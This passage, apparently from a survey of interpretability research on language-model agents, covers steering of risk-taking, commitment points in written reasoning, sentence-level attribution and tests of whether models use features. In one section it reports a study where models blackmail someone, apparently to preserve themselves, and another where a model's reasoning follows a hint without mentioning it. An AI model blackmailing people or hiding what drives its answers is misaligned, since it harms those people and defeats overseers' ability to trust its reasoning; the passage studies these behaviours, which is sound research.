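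The researchers used sparse features from layer 22 of two open models, Gemma-2-9B and LLaMA-3.1-8B, to predict the share of its balance that each model would bet. They first removed the variation explained by the balance and the round number, then fitted a linear readout to the 200 features most closely related to the remaining variation. On new games, the readout explained 17% of the remaining variance for Gemma and 11% for LLaMA, which is better than chance but too weak to predict individual bets.

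The readout also depended on the game. It predicted bet size well in the slot machine and an investment game, but in a roulette-like game it was better at predicting how sharply the model raised its stake after a loss. On Gemma, a readout fitted to one game did worse in another than always guessing the average, even though any two games shared between 56% and 67% of the 200 chosen features. In LLaMA, any two games shared at most 14%.

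Next the researchers added directions to the activations while the model was deciding, and compared the effect with that of random directions of the same size. The readout direction had no more effect than the random ones. They then built another direction by taking the average activation in rounds where the model bet unusually boldly for its balance and round number, and subtracting the average from rounds where it bet unusually cautiously. Adding this direction raised the bets, and removing it cut the average bet from 6.6% of the balance to 2.8% in Gemma and from 21.1% to 15.9% in LLaMA. Removing the readout direction in Gemma changed the average by only 0.3 percentage points.

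Lee and colleagues conclude that the direction that reveals risk differs from the one that sets the bet, but a result in their appendix considerably narrows that conclusion. When they fitted a readout of the same quantity to Gemma's raw activations instead of its sparse features, its direction did change the bets, from 3.4% of the balance near one end of the range they tested to 20.6% at the other. They had no random directions for comparison, but the effect is large. It seems that the information about bold betting did affect the choice, and that the readout from sparse features captured a part of it, or a correlate, that did not.

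Directions built from behaviour can also fail to shift choices as expected. On Gemma, the researchers predicted how directions built for one game would affect choices in the same game or another. Seven of the ten main predictions were correct, but they had set eight as a pass. On LLaMA, the directions built for the investment game and the roulette-like game pushed choices in those same games the wrong way.

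### Why readable information may not decide anything

A feature can correlate with a model's failures without contributing to them. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) tested GPT-2 small on sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which the thing given was "the keys", and on 19 of the other 255. The sparse feature most strongly associated with failure was labelled "cryptographic keys". Removing it from the 45 prompts reduced the number of correct answers from three to two. The feature detected the word "keys", but something else made those prompts hard, even though the label suggests that the model failed because it took the word in the wrong sense. The model still had trouble with the word on new sets of prompts, but this feature was the top correlate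 of failure in only one of five runs.

In other cases the information is about the right thing, but the choice depends more on something else. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* describes three cases in which a model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then chose it. *Representation Without Control* (2026) examined whether Gemma, like people, takes different risks after settled gains and losses than after paper ones. A direction in the layer 18 activations reliably distinguished the two situations, even in new prompts, but steering along it did not reliably change the bets. The paper's favoured explanation is that the model's default habits and the numbers in the prompt affect the size of the bet more than this information does.

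The link may also be weak rather than missing. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) steered models in strategic games with hidden information, along directions that represent their estimates of the hidden variables. The models' actions shifted consistently but only a little. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) found that activations contained the long-run value of the available actions even when an agent picked a poor one. Steering based on these values raised the average reward of Qwen2.5-32B on WebShop, a simulated shopping task, from 0.358 to 0.452. So steering can sometimes increase the influence of information that a model hardly uses.

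When an edit fails to change a model's choice, the edit itself may be at fault. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) could detect a model's errors on medical questions from its activations but could not correct them by adding a fixed direction. The paper notes that when features overlap, pushing along one disturbs the others. Lee and colleagues' two readouts support this concern, because the conclusion about the same information depended on how the researchers fitted the direction. A failure to steer is therefore weaker evidence than a success, though it is stronger when another edit at the same place does change the choice, as happened in Qwen and gemma.

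### Directions made from the model's own choices

The most effective edits in these experiments mostly used directions built from what the model chose, rather than from facts that should have influenced it. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) offered Llama-3.3-70B a choice between 50 tokens for certain and a 50% chance of $n$ tokens. The two are worth the same on average when $n = 100$, but the unsteered model began to prefer the gamble at about $n = 125$, a human-like degree of caution.

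Researchers trained a probe on the model's own safe and risky choices and steered the model along the probe's direction. By adjusting the steering strength, they could set the prize at which the model switched from the certain payment to the gamble almost anywhere between 30 and 200 tokens, with an average error of about 2. Amplifying two sparse features related to risk also shifted this switching point. The model began to gamble at about 75 tokens at a moderate strength and at 65 to 70 at a higher one. The effect of prompt wording was harder to adjust. Describing the agent as "barely risky" had no effect, while "slightly risky" made the model gamble for a prize of only 20 to 25 tokens, no more than half the certain payment.

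Turning up the risk feature can tip the model's choice, but this doesn't show that the feature explains the model's usual caution. In the unsteered model, it was not among the ten most active features, and those at the top concerned comparing probabilities and selecting from a list of options. A less active feature could still matter, but to show that, one would have to remove it from ordinary runs and see whether the switching point moved.

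The probe may partly have learned to detect large prizes, because it was trained on the choices of the unsteered model, which gambled when the prize was large. Steering along the probe's direction would then make the model choose as if the prize were bigger, rather than increase its preference for risk. The commenter on the maze experiments raised a similar doubt about whether an edit changed the mouse's goal or only where it located the cheese.

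Such a direction may also capture the preparation of the answer rather than any reason for it. An agent that is about to ask a question must at some point raise the score of the word that opens a question, and a probe for asking will pick that up. Zavattari and colleagues found signs of this when they repeated their analysis of gemma with a sparse autoencoder. Ten features predicted the choice about as well as the original probe. The researchers then edited several groups of features on 78 needless questions, using the milder strength:

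- Features specific to asking or acting, which had labels such as "user choices" and "unclear or undetermined", flipped none.
- Features that the asking direction shared with the style direction flipped four, too few to rule out chance.
- The ten best predictors, four of which were also in the shared group, flipped seven.

The shared features that had an effect included ones that promote "question", "ask" and "ACTION", the words that begin the two kinds of reply. Features whose labels suggested the model's reasons for asking had no effect. The edit to gemma therefore probably acts late, when the model is already preparing a type of reply. It can tip the choice without revealing why the model was going to ask. This evidence comes from one layer of one model, and all the effects were small.

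### Different models, different places

The layers at which an edit works also vary between models. In Qwen, the stronger edit flipped no questions at layers 12 and 20, 23% at layer 24 and 97% at layer 28. In Phi-4, it flipped every question at every tested layer from 22 to 34. The best layers in the five families lay between 55% and 81% of the way through the network, so a researcher cannot reuse one model's location in another.

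Changing a single layer may not be enough to change a model's choices. Asking Gemma to set itself a goal raised its average bet from 5.1% of its balance to 21.6%. When Lee and colleagues copied the output of layer 22 from runs with the goal prompt into runs without it, the average bet stayed between 6.8% and 8.1%. Their direction for bold betting worked when they added it to six consecutive layers, 16 to 21 in Gemma and 14 to 19 in LLaMA, though the ranges were slightly different for LLaMA's other games.

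Knowing where an edit works is also not enough to show a researcher how to repair the model permanently. Zavattari and colleagues fine-tuned each model in two ways to stop it from asking needless questions. One method trained only the layers around the place where the edit worked, and the other trained all the layers on the same data. A model passed if it needed far fewer corrections, lost at most ten of its roughly 100 justified questions, and lost little of its general ability.

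On Qwen, the narrow training passed in all three runs, while training every layer made the model stop asking 11 to 14 justified questions. On gemma, training every layer worked well, but the narrow training produced a model that never asked anything, even when the request was ambiguous. Training a band of three of gemma's 26 layers was not enough for it to learn the corrections. With eight to twelve layers, it learned never to ask, and it needed 18 to learn to ask only when necessary.

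A small overlap between the asking direction and the style direction does not guarantee that narrow training will work. The two directions were nearly perpendicular in Qwen (a cosine of 0.12) and overlapped more in gemma (0.52), which suggested that narrow training works when the overlap is small. That prediction failed on OLMo-3, which had the smallest overlap at 0.07. Narrow training lost 15 justified questions there, while training every layer lost none.

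Edits worked best near the middle of the network in OLMo-3, but much later in Qwen and gemma. So the researchers wrote down a second rule, that narrow training near the middle makes a model lose too many justified questions. Both rules correctly predicted that the training would fail on Nemo. On Phi-4, the first rule predicted that the training would pass, and the second that the model would lose too many justified questions. Both were wrong, because the model kept enough of those questions but the training reduced the work of supervising it by only 28%, short of the 50% target.

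The researchers had agreed beforehand to stop if their rules failed, and did not propose a third rule. When they later repeated the whole procedure on Phi-4, the reduction was 49.5% in one run and 72% in another, and the run with the 72% reduction passed every test. A rule based on fixed properties of a model could not have predicted all three results, because the same model passed once and failed twice.

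## How can a choice be traced when the model reasons at length first?

In the experiments on needless questions, the model chose straight after reading the prompt, so the researchers knew which token to examine. Many models now write out their reasoning before they act, often for hundreds or thousands of tokens, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose an agent writes early on that the workspace holds one draft for Sam, and 800 tokens later writes that it should therefore ship the draft. Patching at the last token before the action would probably find components that read "ship" from the previous sentence. That finding would be correct, but it wouldn't explain why the model wrote the sentence.

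The written reasoning also carries part of the computation. A transformer has no memory apart from the tokens so far and the activations it computes from them. If a calculation needs more steps than the layers can perform at one token, the model can write down an intermediate result and read it back later. An explanation of the final choice therefore has to cover the written reasoning as well as the activations.

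### When the choice settles

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* studies this with gpt-oss-20b, which moves through a 9-by-9 grid of text characters, where it has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step the prompt shows the current grid and whether the model holds the key, but none of its earlier moves or reasoning. The model reasons for a median of 1,480 tokens, then moves left, right, up or down.

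To find out when it settles on a move, the researchers cut the reasoning off at up to 80 places per decision, usually about 20 tokens apart, and added a fixed phrase that forces an immediate answer. The logits for the four moves show which move the model prefers at that point. If $\hat{a}_k$ is the preferred move at cut $k$, the *commitment point* is the earliest cut after which the preference never changes:

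$$k^{*} = \min\{k : \hat{a}_{k'} = \hat{a}_k \ \text{for all } k' \ge k\}$$

If the preferred moves at six successive cuts were up, left, up, left, left and left, the commitment point would be the fourth cut.

Across 1,276 decisions, the median commitment point came 49% of the way through the reasoning. The average probability of the eventual move rose gradually, from 0.35 in the first tenth of the text to 0.92 in the final quarter, and the preferred move changed six times on average before it settled. In 753 decisions the researchers also found a written commitment, a concluding sentence that names the final move and is not followed by a sentence naming a different one. The preference settled before that sentence in all but one of these decisions, with a median lead of 523 tokens.

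The commitment point can be identified only in hindsight, so it doesn't establish that the model had decided by then and that the rest of its reasoning had no effect. Even when the eventual move already had a probability above 0.9, the preference later switched in about 9% of cases. A forced answer can also reflect a default. Before any reasoning, the model gave "right" an average probability of 0.66 in decisions where it eventually moved right, but gave "up" and "down" only 0.14 in decisions that ended with those moves. Decisions to move right also settled earliest, at a median of 39% of the reasoning, and decisions to move down settled latest, at 61%.

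Corrected facts rarely explain why the model's preferred move changed. At each stage the researchers separately asked the model about the four neighbouring cells, the key and the door. Of 682 changes in the preferred move, only 14 coincided with a change in whether any of the six answers was correct. In 66 of the 161 changes from a good move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct. But none of the questions were about the route to the goal, so the answers could not reveal a mistake in planning it.

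The commitment point depends on the model as well as the task. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) made models answer problems in mathematics, logic and science before they had finished reasoning. They placed the commitment point at the sentence that raised the model's confidence the most. Across the datasets, gpt-oss-20b reached it 43% to 68% of the way through its reasoning, and a Gemma model at only 13% to 23%. For gpt-oss-20b, the rise in confidence at that sentence was typically 4.6 times the next largest, a much sharper change than in the grid world. However, they excluded problems that the model could answer without reasoning and those where reasoning raised its confidence only modestly. This selection makes a large jump more likely.

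Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning it has little or no effect on the answer. To test this, they altered randomly chosen numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on hard mathematics problems. With a fifth of the numbers altered, the answer stayed the same 95% of the time when the changes came after the boundary and 61% when they came before it. With half altered, those figures fell to 72% and 27%. The earlier text clearly affects the answer more, but altering the later text can still change it.

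The difficulty of the question also matters. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) could read a model's final answer from its activations well before the text revealed it, especially on easy recall questions. They found more genuine reasoning on hard questions that required several steps.

### Editing the text and editing the activations

In the grid world, changing the reasoning text had a large effect on the choice. For 396 pairs of decisions, the researchers combined the prompt from one decision with the first 10%, 50% or 90% of the reasoning from the other, which had ended in a different move. At all three lengths, the model gave the move from the transplanted reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move from the original prompt. The transplanted text probably included its own description of the grid, so the model may have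 been responding to different facts as well as different reasoning.

Adding one sentence often changed the model's choice. The researchers appended a claim that the model's second choice was the correct move, then forced an answer. The model always switched to that move when its probability for the move it would otherwise have made was below 0.7, and switched 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 0.95. Adding a neutral sentence instead changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases.

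Editing the activations of the last 12 reasoning tokens before the forced answer was much less effective. Steering them towards a particular move succeeded no more often than a random push (3.6% each). Swapping in a few dimensions from another run never produced the intended move, but replacing the entire state of the 12 tokens produced the other run's move in 20.8% of cases at the best layer.

This comparison favours the text because transplanting text changes the activations at every layer for hundreds of tokens, while the largest activation edit changed one layer at 12 positions. The model could still attend to all the earlier reasoning when it answered, so the 20.8% reflects only the part of the effect that passes through those 12 positions at that layer. The information that determines the move may sit at an earlier token, or the model may read it directly from many positions.

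The low-dimensional edits are even harder to interpret because the researchers had no positive control, meaning a direction already known to steer this model. They could not tell whether they had edited the wrong place or whether their edits were too crude to work anywhere. They conclude only that the edits they tried did not reliably control the move, and they explicitly reject the stronger conclusion that the model doesn't use the information.

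### Finding the sentence that mattered

Since the text carries so much of the effect, researchers can trace a choice by changing individual sentences. Forcing the model to answer right after a sentence is a poor test of that sentence's importance, because an early sentence can start a calculation whose result appears much later. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model has to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first heads for 20. That is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits. In sentence 13, the model sets out to convert the number to decimal, which eventually leads it to the correct answer of 19. Forcing an answer right after sentence 13 misses its importance, because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

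Bogdan and colleagues therefore let the model finish. For each sentence $S_i$, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, so that the model wrote a new sentence $T_i$ in its place. They kept the cases where $T_i$ differed in meaning from $S_i$ and compared the final answers $A$:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{KL}\big[\,p(A \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\ \|\ p(A \mid S_i)\,\big]$$

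The divergence $D_{KL}$ is zero if the two distributions of answers are the same and grows as they differ more. In 20 solutions to difficult mathematics problems, sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step scored highest. Forced answers had instead pointed to sentences that performed calculations, but many of those calculations may have followed from a plan already made.

A model can also repeat a removed idea a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the reasoning. They applied this to a scenario in which models blackmail someone, apparently to preserve themselves. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. Statements that planned the blackmail had more influence. Someone who only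 read the reasoning could easily have mistaken the stated motive for the cause.

In the same scenario, inserting handwritten sentences of doubt or ethical concern had little effect, while sentences with similar meanings that the model had produced at that point sometimes eliminated the blackmail. One handwritten sentence often flipped the move in the grid world, but that sentence named a particular move and the model had to answer immediately. In the blackmail scenario, the model could keep reasoning and ignore or overrule the insertion.

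Sometimes no single sentence in the reasoning determines the choice. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, and selected reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied the opening of this reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had slightly biased many sentences, so a search for one decisive sentence would have missed most of its effect.

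A reasoning step is *decorative* if it has minimal causal effect on the answer. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) looks for such steps by altering the numbers in a step, both with the earlier steps intact and with their numbers altered too. Testing both ways helps because a step that repeats an earlier result may appear to have no effect unless the earlier result is also altered.

### Scoring a whole response

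Researchers can still look inside the model without choosing one decisive token. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, patch an attention head as in the standard experiment, but measure its effect on an entire response. Let $x'$ be a prompt that asks for prose and $x$ one that asks for verse, with $r'$ and $r$ the model's responses to them. The score for head $c$ is

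$$\log P\big(r \mid x';\, c \leftarrow c(x)\big) - \log P\big(r' \mid x';\, c \leftarrow c(x)\big)$$

The log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so the score extends the logit difference from two tokens to two whole responses. A true indirect effect would also subtract the score without the patch, but that score is the same for every head, so leaving it out doesn't change their ranking.

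The researchers ranked heads this way for refusing requests, reducing flattery and writing verse, then steered the highest-ranked heads in three chat models. Across many settings, steering these heads succeeded 40% of the time on average, compared with 34% for heads chosen by probes and 27% for heads chosen at random. On new datasets, success rates ranged from 10–30% for reducing flattery to 20–80% for writing verse. On the original flattery data, steering a random 3% of heads could succeed every time, so success there is weak evidence that the chosen heads were special.

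For Sam's draft, one could compare a full piece of reasoning that ends in shipping with one that ends in a question. But each token's probability depends on the tokens before it. Once the reasoning includes "there is only one draft", the rest of that version will be likely with or without the patch, so the score may mostly reflect heads that affect how the reasoning begins. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues did not test models that reason at length before they answer.

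### Tracing an action to an earlier step

Agents also act on tool results, stored memories and earlier messages. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, reveal an agent's history one step at a time and credit each step with the change it makes to the log probability of the final action. In one example, a customer asks about a late delivery and the agent issues a refund. The method traces the refund to a stored memory of earlier refunds that had earned high scores. An alternative, leave-one-out, removes one step at a time from the full history and measures how much less likely the action becomes. If two steps contain the same information, the first method tends to credit the earlier one, while leave-one-out may credit neither.

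Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, compared the two methods on about 1,350 runs with a labelled main cause. Leave-one-out ranked that cause first in 53.7% of runs, compared with 36.9% for the step-by-step method. The step-by-step method did better when the agent was simply carrying out the user's task, at 62.1% against 37.2%. For unsafe actions, leave-one-out found the labelled cause 85.2% of the time when that cause came immediately before the action, but 36.8% when other steps came between them.

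The right explanation of a choice can also depend on what someone wants to know about it. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that cancels a flight reservation. The company's policy and the customer's confirmation explain why it cancelled, while the customer's original request explains where it got the reservation number. On the paper's benchmark of such questions, its best system found the labelled source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the best large model prompted directly.

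In both benchmarks, language models helped to produce the labels, and a high score means agreement with a plausible reading of the record. Liu and colleagues say that their task is separate from finding causes inside the acting model. Their system uses gradients from small substitute models and never examines the acting model. In one comparison, some substitutes ranked the sources better than the acting model did. An explanation that fits the record well may therefore miss what caused the choice.

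Rerunning an agent from a given step is closer to a causal test, but a change in the outcome doesn't show that this step caused it. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, constructs an agent whose retrieval step returns 0 or 1 with equal probability. A later step copies this value 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise, and the outcome is the average of the two values. Suppose both values were 1 in the original run, so the outcome was 1. When the agent is rerun from the retrieval onwards, the average outcome is 0.5, a drop of 0.5. Rerunning it from an irrelevant step before the retrieval gives the same drop, because the agent then repeats the retrieval too.

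Mahale solves this by reusing the original random draws in all later steps. The irrelevant step then has no effect, and the retrieval keeps its effect of 0.5. Bogdan and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing two sets of fresh continuations, rather than comparing new runs with one original outcome.

Reusing the draws can still hide a real cause. In the one run in ten where the later step reverses the retrieved value, changing the retrieval moves the two values in opposite directions, so the outcome stays at 0.5. The measured effect is exactly zero even though the retrieval contributes directly to the outcome. As with the failed activation edits, a zero result does not prove that the step did nothing.

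### Predicting twenty choices in a row

Suppose researchers overcome these difficulties and can predict each of an agent's choices with 95% accuracy. If the errors are independent, the chance of predicting 20 choices in a row correctly is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

They would need about 99.5% accuracy on each choice to raise that chance to 90%. Predicting every choice correctly is much harder if each sentence counts as a choice. The solutions that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 144 sentences, and a researcher with 95% accuracy per sentence would predict all 144 correctly about once in 1,600 attempts.

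Errors in a real run are unlikely to be independent. In general,

$$P(\text{all 20 right}) = \prod_{i=1}^{20} P(\text{choice } i \text{ right} \mid \text{all earlier choices right})$$

With 95% accuracy on each choice, the chance of getting all 20 right can be anywhere from 0 to 95%. It is 95% if all the errors fall in the same runs, and 0 if every run contains exactly one error. Suppose nine runs in ten are ordinary, with 99% accuracy per choice, and the tenth is unusual, with 59% accuracy. The average is still 95%, but the chance of getting all 20 right rises to about 74%, with almost none of the unusual runs entirely correct. A hidden influence such as the hint in Macar and colleagues' experiment could produce this pattern, because it biases many steps of the same run.

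The number of correct predictions also depends on whether the researcher sees what the agent actually did before predicting its next choice. If so, one mistake need not affect the next prediction, and 19 of the 20 will be right on average. But a researcher who forecasts the whole run in advance has to build on earlier predictions. If the researcher predicts that the agent will ship Sam's draft and it asks a question instead, the later predictions may concern a situation that never arises. In the worst case, every prediction after the first mistake is wrong, and an average of only about 12 of the 20 will be right. The chance of getting all 20 right is still 36%, because that requires making no mistakes.

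Dependence between steps can also make the final outcome easier to predict than the steps themselves. A model may later restore an idea it left out, and an agent in a grid may reach the same cell by two routes, so a prediction can be wrong about one step and still right about the end. Some errors are unavoidable because these models sample their text at random. If a model takes an option 95% of the time in a given situation, predictions based on even a perfect account of its internals will be wrong for about one choice in 20. For a long run, it is therefore fairer to ask researchers for the probability of each outcome and compare their forecasts with the results of many reruns.

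## Does changing a choice by editing a feature show that the model uses it?

Zavattari and colleagues got Qwen to act in nearly all the cases where it had asked a needless question, but only by pushing an activation well past its average on requests where the model acts. This doesn't show what normally makes Qwen ask, because a large edit can work through parts of the network that are inactive on ordinary inputs.

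Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, separate four claims that researchers often run together:

- **Association:** the feature tracks a concept, including on inputs that played no part in finding it.
- **Control:** editing the feature changes the behaviour.
- **Sufficiency:** values that the feature takes on ordinary inputs are enough to reproduce the behaviour.
- **Use:** the model's own computation of the behaviour depends on the feature.

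A feature's *natural range* is the set of values it has on ordinary, unedited inputs. An edit of any size can support a claim of control, but for claims of sufficiency and use, Che and Li accept only edits that set the feature to values they have observed on ordinary inputs.

### Installation, removal and rescue

The tests start from pairs of matched inputs. The model shows the behaviour more on $x_1$ than on $x_0$, and the feature has the values $Z_1$ and $Z_0$ on them. Let $Y(x, z)$ be the behaviour on input $x$ when the experimenter sets the feature to $z$. The average difference between the unedited inputs is the *natural contrast*:

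$$\Delta_{nat} = \mathbb{E}\big[Y(x_1, Z_1) - Y(x_0, Z_0)\big]$$

*Installation* copies the feature's value from $x_1$ into $x_0$, and *removal* copies it the other way. Che and Li express both effects as fractions of the natural contrast:

$$\rho_{install} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[Y(x_0, Z_1) - Y(x_0, Z_0)\big]}{\Delta_{nat}}, \qquad \rho_{remove} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[Y(x_1, Z_1) - Y(x_1, Z_0)\big]}{\Delta_{nat}}$$

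Suppose a feature for "exactly one match" has the value 4 when the workspace holds one draft for Sam and 0 when it holds two. The logit difference between acting and asking is 3 with one draft and -2 with two, a natural contrast of 5. If installing the value 4 in the two-draft workspace raises the logit difference only to -1, then $\rho_{install} = 1/5 = 0.2$. Setting the feature to 40 might raise the difference to 3 and make the agent ship a draft, but the feature never reaches 40 without intervention. The feature would therefore give strong control over the choice but be only weakly sufficient for it at its natural value.

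*Downstream rescue* is a second test of use. The experimenter edits an earlier layer so that both the feature and the behaviour change, then restores the feature to its original value while leaving the earlier edit in place. The score is the share of the lost behaviour that returns. Che and Li use the larger of the removal and rescue scores as the strength of use because each test can miss a cause that the other finds, as with patching in two directions.

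### The "unknown entity" feature

In 2025 Javier Ferrando and colleagues reported that Gemma 2 2B has sparse features that track whether it can recall facts about a named film, city, song or basketball player. One of them fires more on names for which the model gets every tested fact wrong. Turning this feature up made the model abstain, for example by responding that it didn't know the answer or that the film didn't exist. This seems to show that Gemma abstains because the feature fires.

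Che and Li first confirmed that the feature was associated with unknown names and could control abstention. On new pairs of one known and one unknown name, using the feature to pick the unknown name was right about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Steering at the published strength raised abstention from 33% to 79% on 400 questions about unknown names.

They then edited the feature only at the last token of the name, on another 400 such questions. Setting it to about 15.5, near the top of its natural range, raised abstention by 1.5 percentage points (95% interval -1.2 to 4.2). Setting it to 117.8, the value the published steering reaches, raised abstention by 12 points, but the feature never exceeded 31.7 on any unedited question. The 1.5-point increase should be compared with this 12-point increase rather than with the larger effect of the published steering. The published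 steering also edited all the later tokens of the prompt, which probably explains much of its larger effect.

Installation gave a similar result. Gemma abstained on 30% of questions about known names and 58% of matched questions about unknown names. Copying the feature's values from the unknown names into the known ones transferred 12% of this difference, and the reverse edit removed 7%. With only 148 pairs, the share installed could be anywhere from zero to a third. Che and Li did not run the rescue test on this feature, so Gemma may still use it in a way that removal can't detect.

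A test of the companion "known entity" feature produced a clearer negative result. Che and Li asked the same question using either a common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", or a rare one, such as "BFP4F". Accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. Copying the whole residual stream at the name's token from the common-name run into the rare-name run raised accuracy by 10.6 points, so the residual stream there carried nearly all the benefit. Copying only the feature's value lowered accuracy by 0.2 points.

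### Sufficient without being necessary, and the reverse

The tests can give high scores. Che and Li applied them to 147 features that Marks and colleagues had labelled as relevant to verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small model. They also tested one direction in Llama and one in Gemma, each the difference between the model's average activations on known and unknown names.

| What they edited | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
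|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement features, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| "Unknown entity" feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |

The agreement features nearly reproduce the whole behaviour, and removing them almost eliminates it. Che and Li tested them on new nouns because the released test sentences repeated the nouns used to label the features. Editing random sets of features that fire about as often as the agreement features changed the logit difference by at most 0.65, compared with a natural contrast of 7.32.

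In Llama, installing the direction raised abstention on known names from 30% to 70%, close to the model's 75% on unknown names. Removing it from unknown names lowered abstention only from 75% to 72%. The value is nearly enough to produce the behaviour, but the model barely depends on it at that token. Other tokens or directions may carry the same information, or later components may compensate for the edit. An edit at an earlier layer lowered abstention to 62%, and restoring the direction brought it back only to 66%, a rescue score which suggests that the earlier edit also affects abstention through other routes.

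Gemma shows the opposite pattern. Removing the direction lowered abstention on unknown names from 58% to 41%, but installing it raised abstention on known names only from 30% to 38%. This is consistent with abstention requiring both the direction and something else that is missing when the name is known. For instance, Gemma may have an answer for a known name that outweighs the installed value. The entity results are harder to interpret than the agreement results because the names in a pair differ in more than familiarity, whereas the agreement sentences differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural.

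An experimenter who only installed the directions would conclude that Llama's drives the behaviour and Gemma's plays little part in it. One who only removed them would conclude the reverse.

In the two Gemma rows, removing the direction had a much larger effect than removing the sparse feature, and the intervals don't overlap. So information about whether a name is familiar does affect Gemma's choice, but the feature with the matching label captures little of it.

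### How to write a value into the model

"Setting a feature to 4" can mean several different edits, because a sparse autoencoder reads a feature with one set of weights and writes it back with another. For the unknown-entity feature, moving the activation one unit along the feature's direction raises its reading by only about 0.28. The readings on matched unknown and known names differ by 4.6 on average, so producing that difference means moving the activation about 16 units. The edited activation may therefore be unnatural even when the feature's reading is within its natural range.

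Che and Li tried two ways of setting the values of the agreement features. The first adds the required amount along each feature's direction. Because the directions overlap, reading the features again gives slightly different values from those requested. The second searches for a change to the activation that makes the new readings match the requested values almost exactly.

The more exact method reproduced the behaviour less well. Installation fell from 0.95 to 0.80 and rescue from 0.88 to 0.56, while removal stayed about the same. Later layers read the residual stream itself, so matching the autoencoder's readings doesn't ensure that they receive what they would on a natural input. Both methods gave the right verb on about 99% of pairs, so counting correct verbs would not have shown the difference.

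### When the cause is spread out

Testing a feature at only one layer and token can badly understate its effect. To check that natural values can change behaviour, Che and Li found a direction in Gemma for refusing an instruction. Setting it to its average value for refusals, at the last prompt token in one layer, raised refusal by 29 points. Setting it to zero there lowered refusal by only 5 points, but removing it at every layer and token lowered refusal by 45 points on the same prompts.

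The Llama direction and the unknown-entity feature could have similar effects at other places that their low removal scores don't reflect. The agreement features had an advantage because Che and Li edited 147 of them together across six layers, but edited only one feature or direction at one token in the entity tests. Editing many features together risks producing a combination of values that never occurs naturally, even if each value does.

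### Waking a dormant pathway

An edit can also make a feature's role seem larger than it is. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) defines a *hidden pathway* as a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural inputs in a given context but becomes active and influences behaviour under an edit. Other departures from natural activations are harmless because they don't affect later computation. Researchers cannot tell the two cases apart from the output alone. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains that the problem is hard because nobody knows which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason.

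The best-known example comes from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda. As in the two-coordinate example given earlier, the patch mixes a direction that never affects the output (*disconnected*) with one that could but has the same value on both inputs (*dormant*). A network with three hidden units shows how convincing the result can look. For an input $x$, it computes

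$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3 = x$$

The first unit is disconnected, the second is dormant and the third carries the signal. Suppose the input is 1 and the experimenter patches in values from a run with input 5. Patching the third unit gives $h = (1, 0, 5)$ and an output of 5. Patching along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ does not change the third unit. It gives $h = (3, 2, 1)$, and the output is again $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$.

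The researchers found a similar effect in GPT-2 small when it had to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. They trained a direction in the hidden activations of one MLP layer to reverse the model's preference. On new names and sentences, patching along this direction removed 46.7% of the logit difference between the names. Patching all of the layer's hidden activations instead made the model slightly more confident in the right name. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero, the effect fell to 13.5%.

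Such a layer has many disconnected directions because it compresses 3,072 hidden values into 768 outputs. The researchers found an effective direction even after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so finding one is little evidence of what the layer learned. They also considered whether the layer contains two real signals that normally cancel, but thought it unlikely that strong signals would often cancel so precisely. A direction in the residual stream passed the same checks. It removed 140.7% of the logit difference, and still removed 127.5% without the part that the name-copying heads ignore.

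### The reply to the illusion argument

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations often vary along directions that the next weights map to zero, so a faithful representation can include a component along those directions. In their view, these effects are "simply facts about how networks work".

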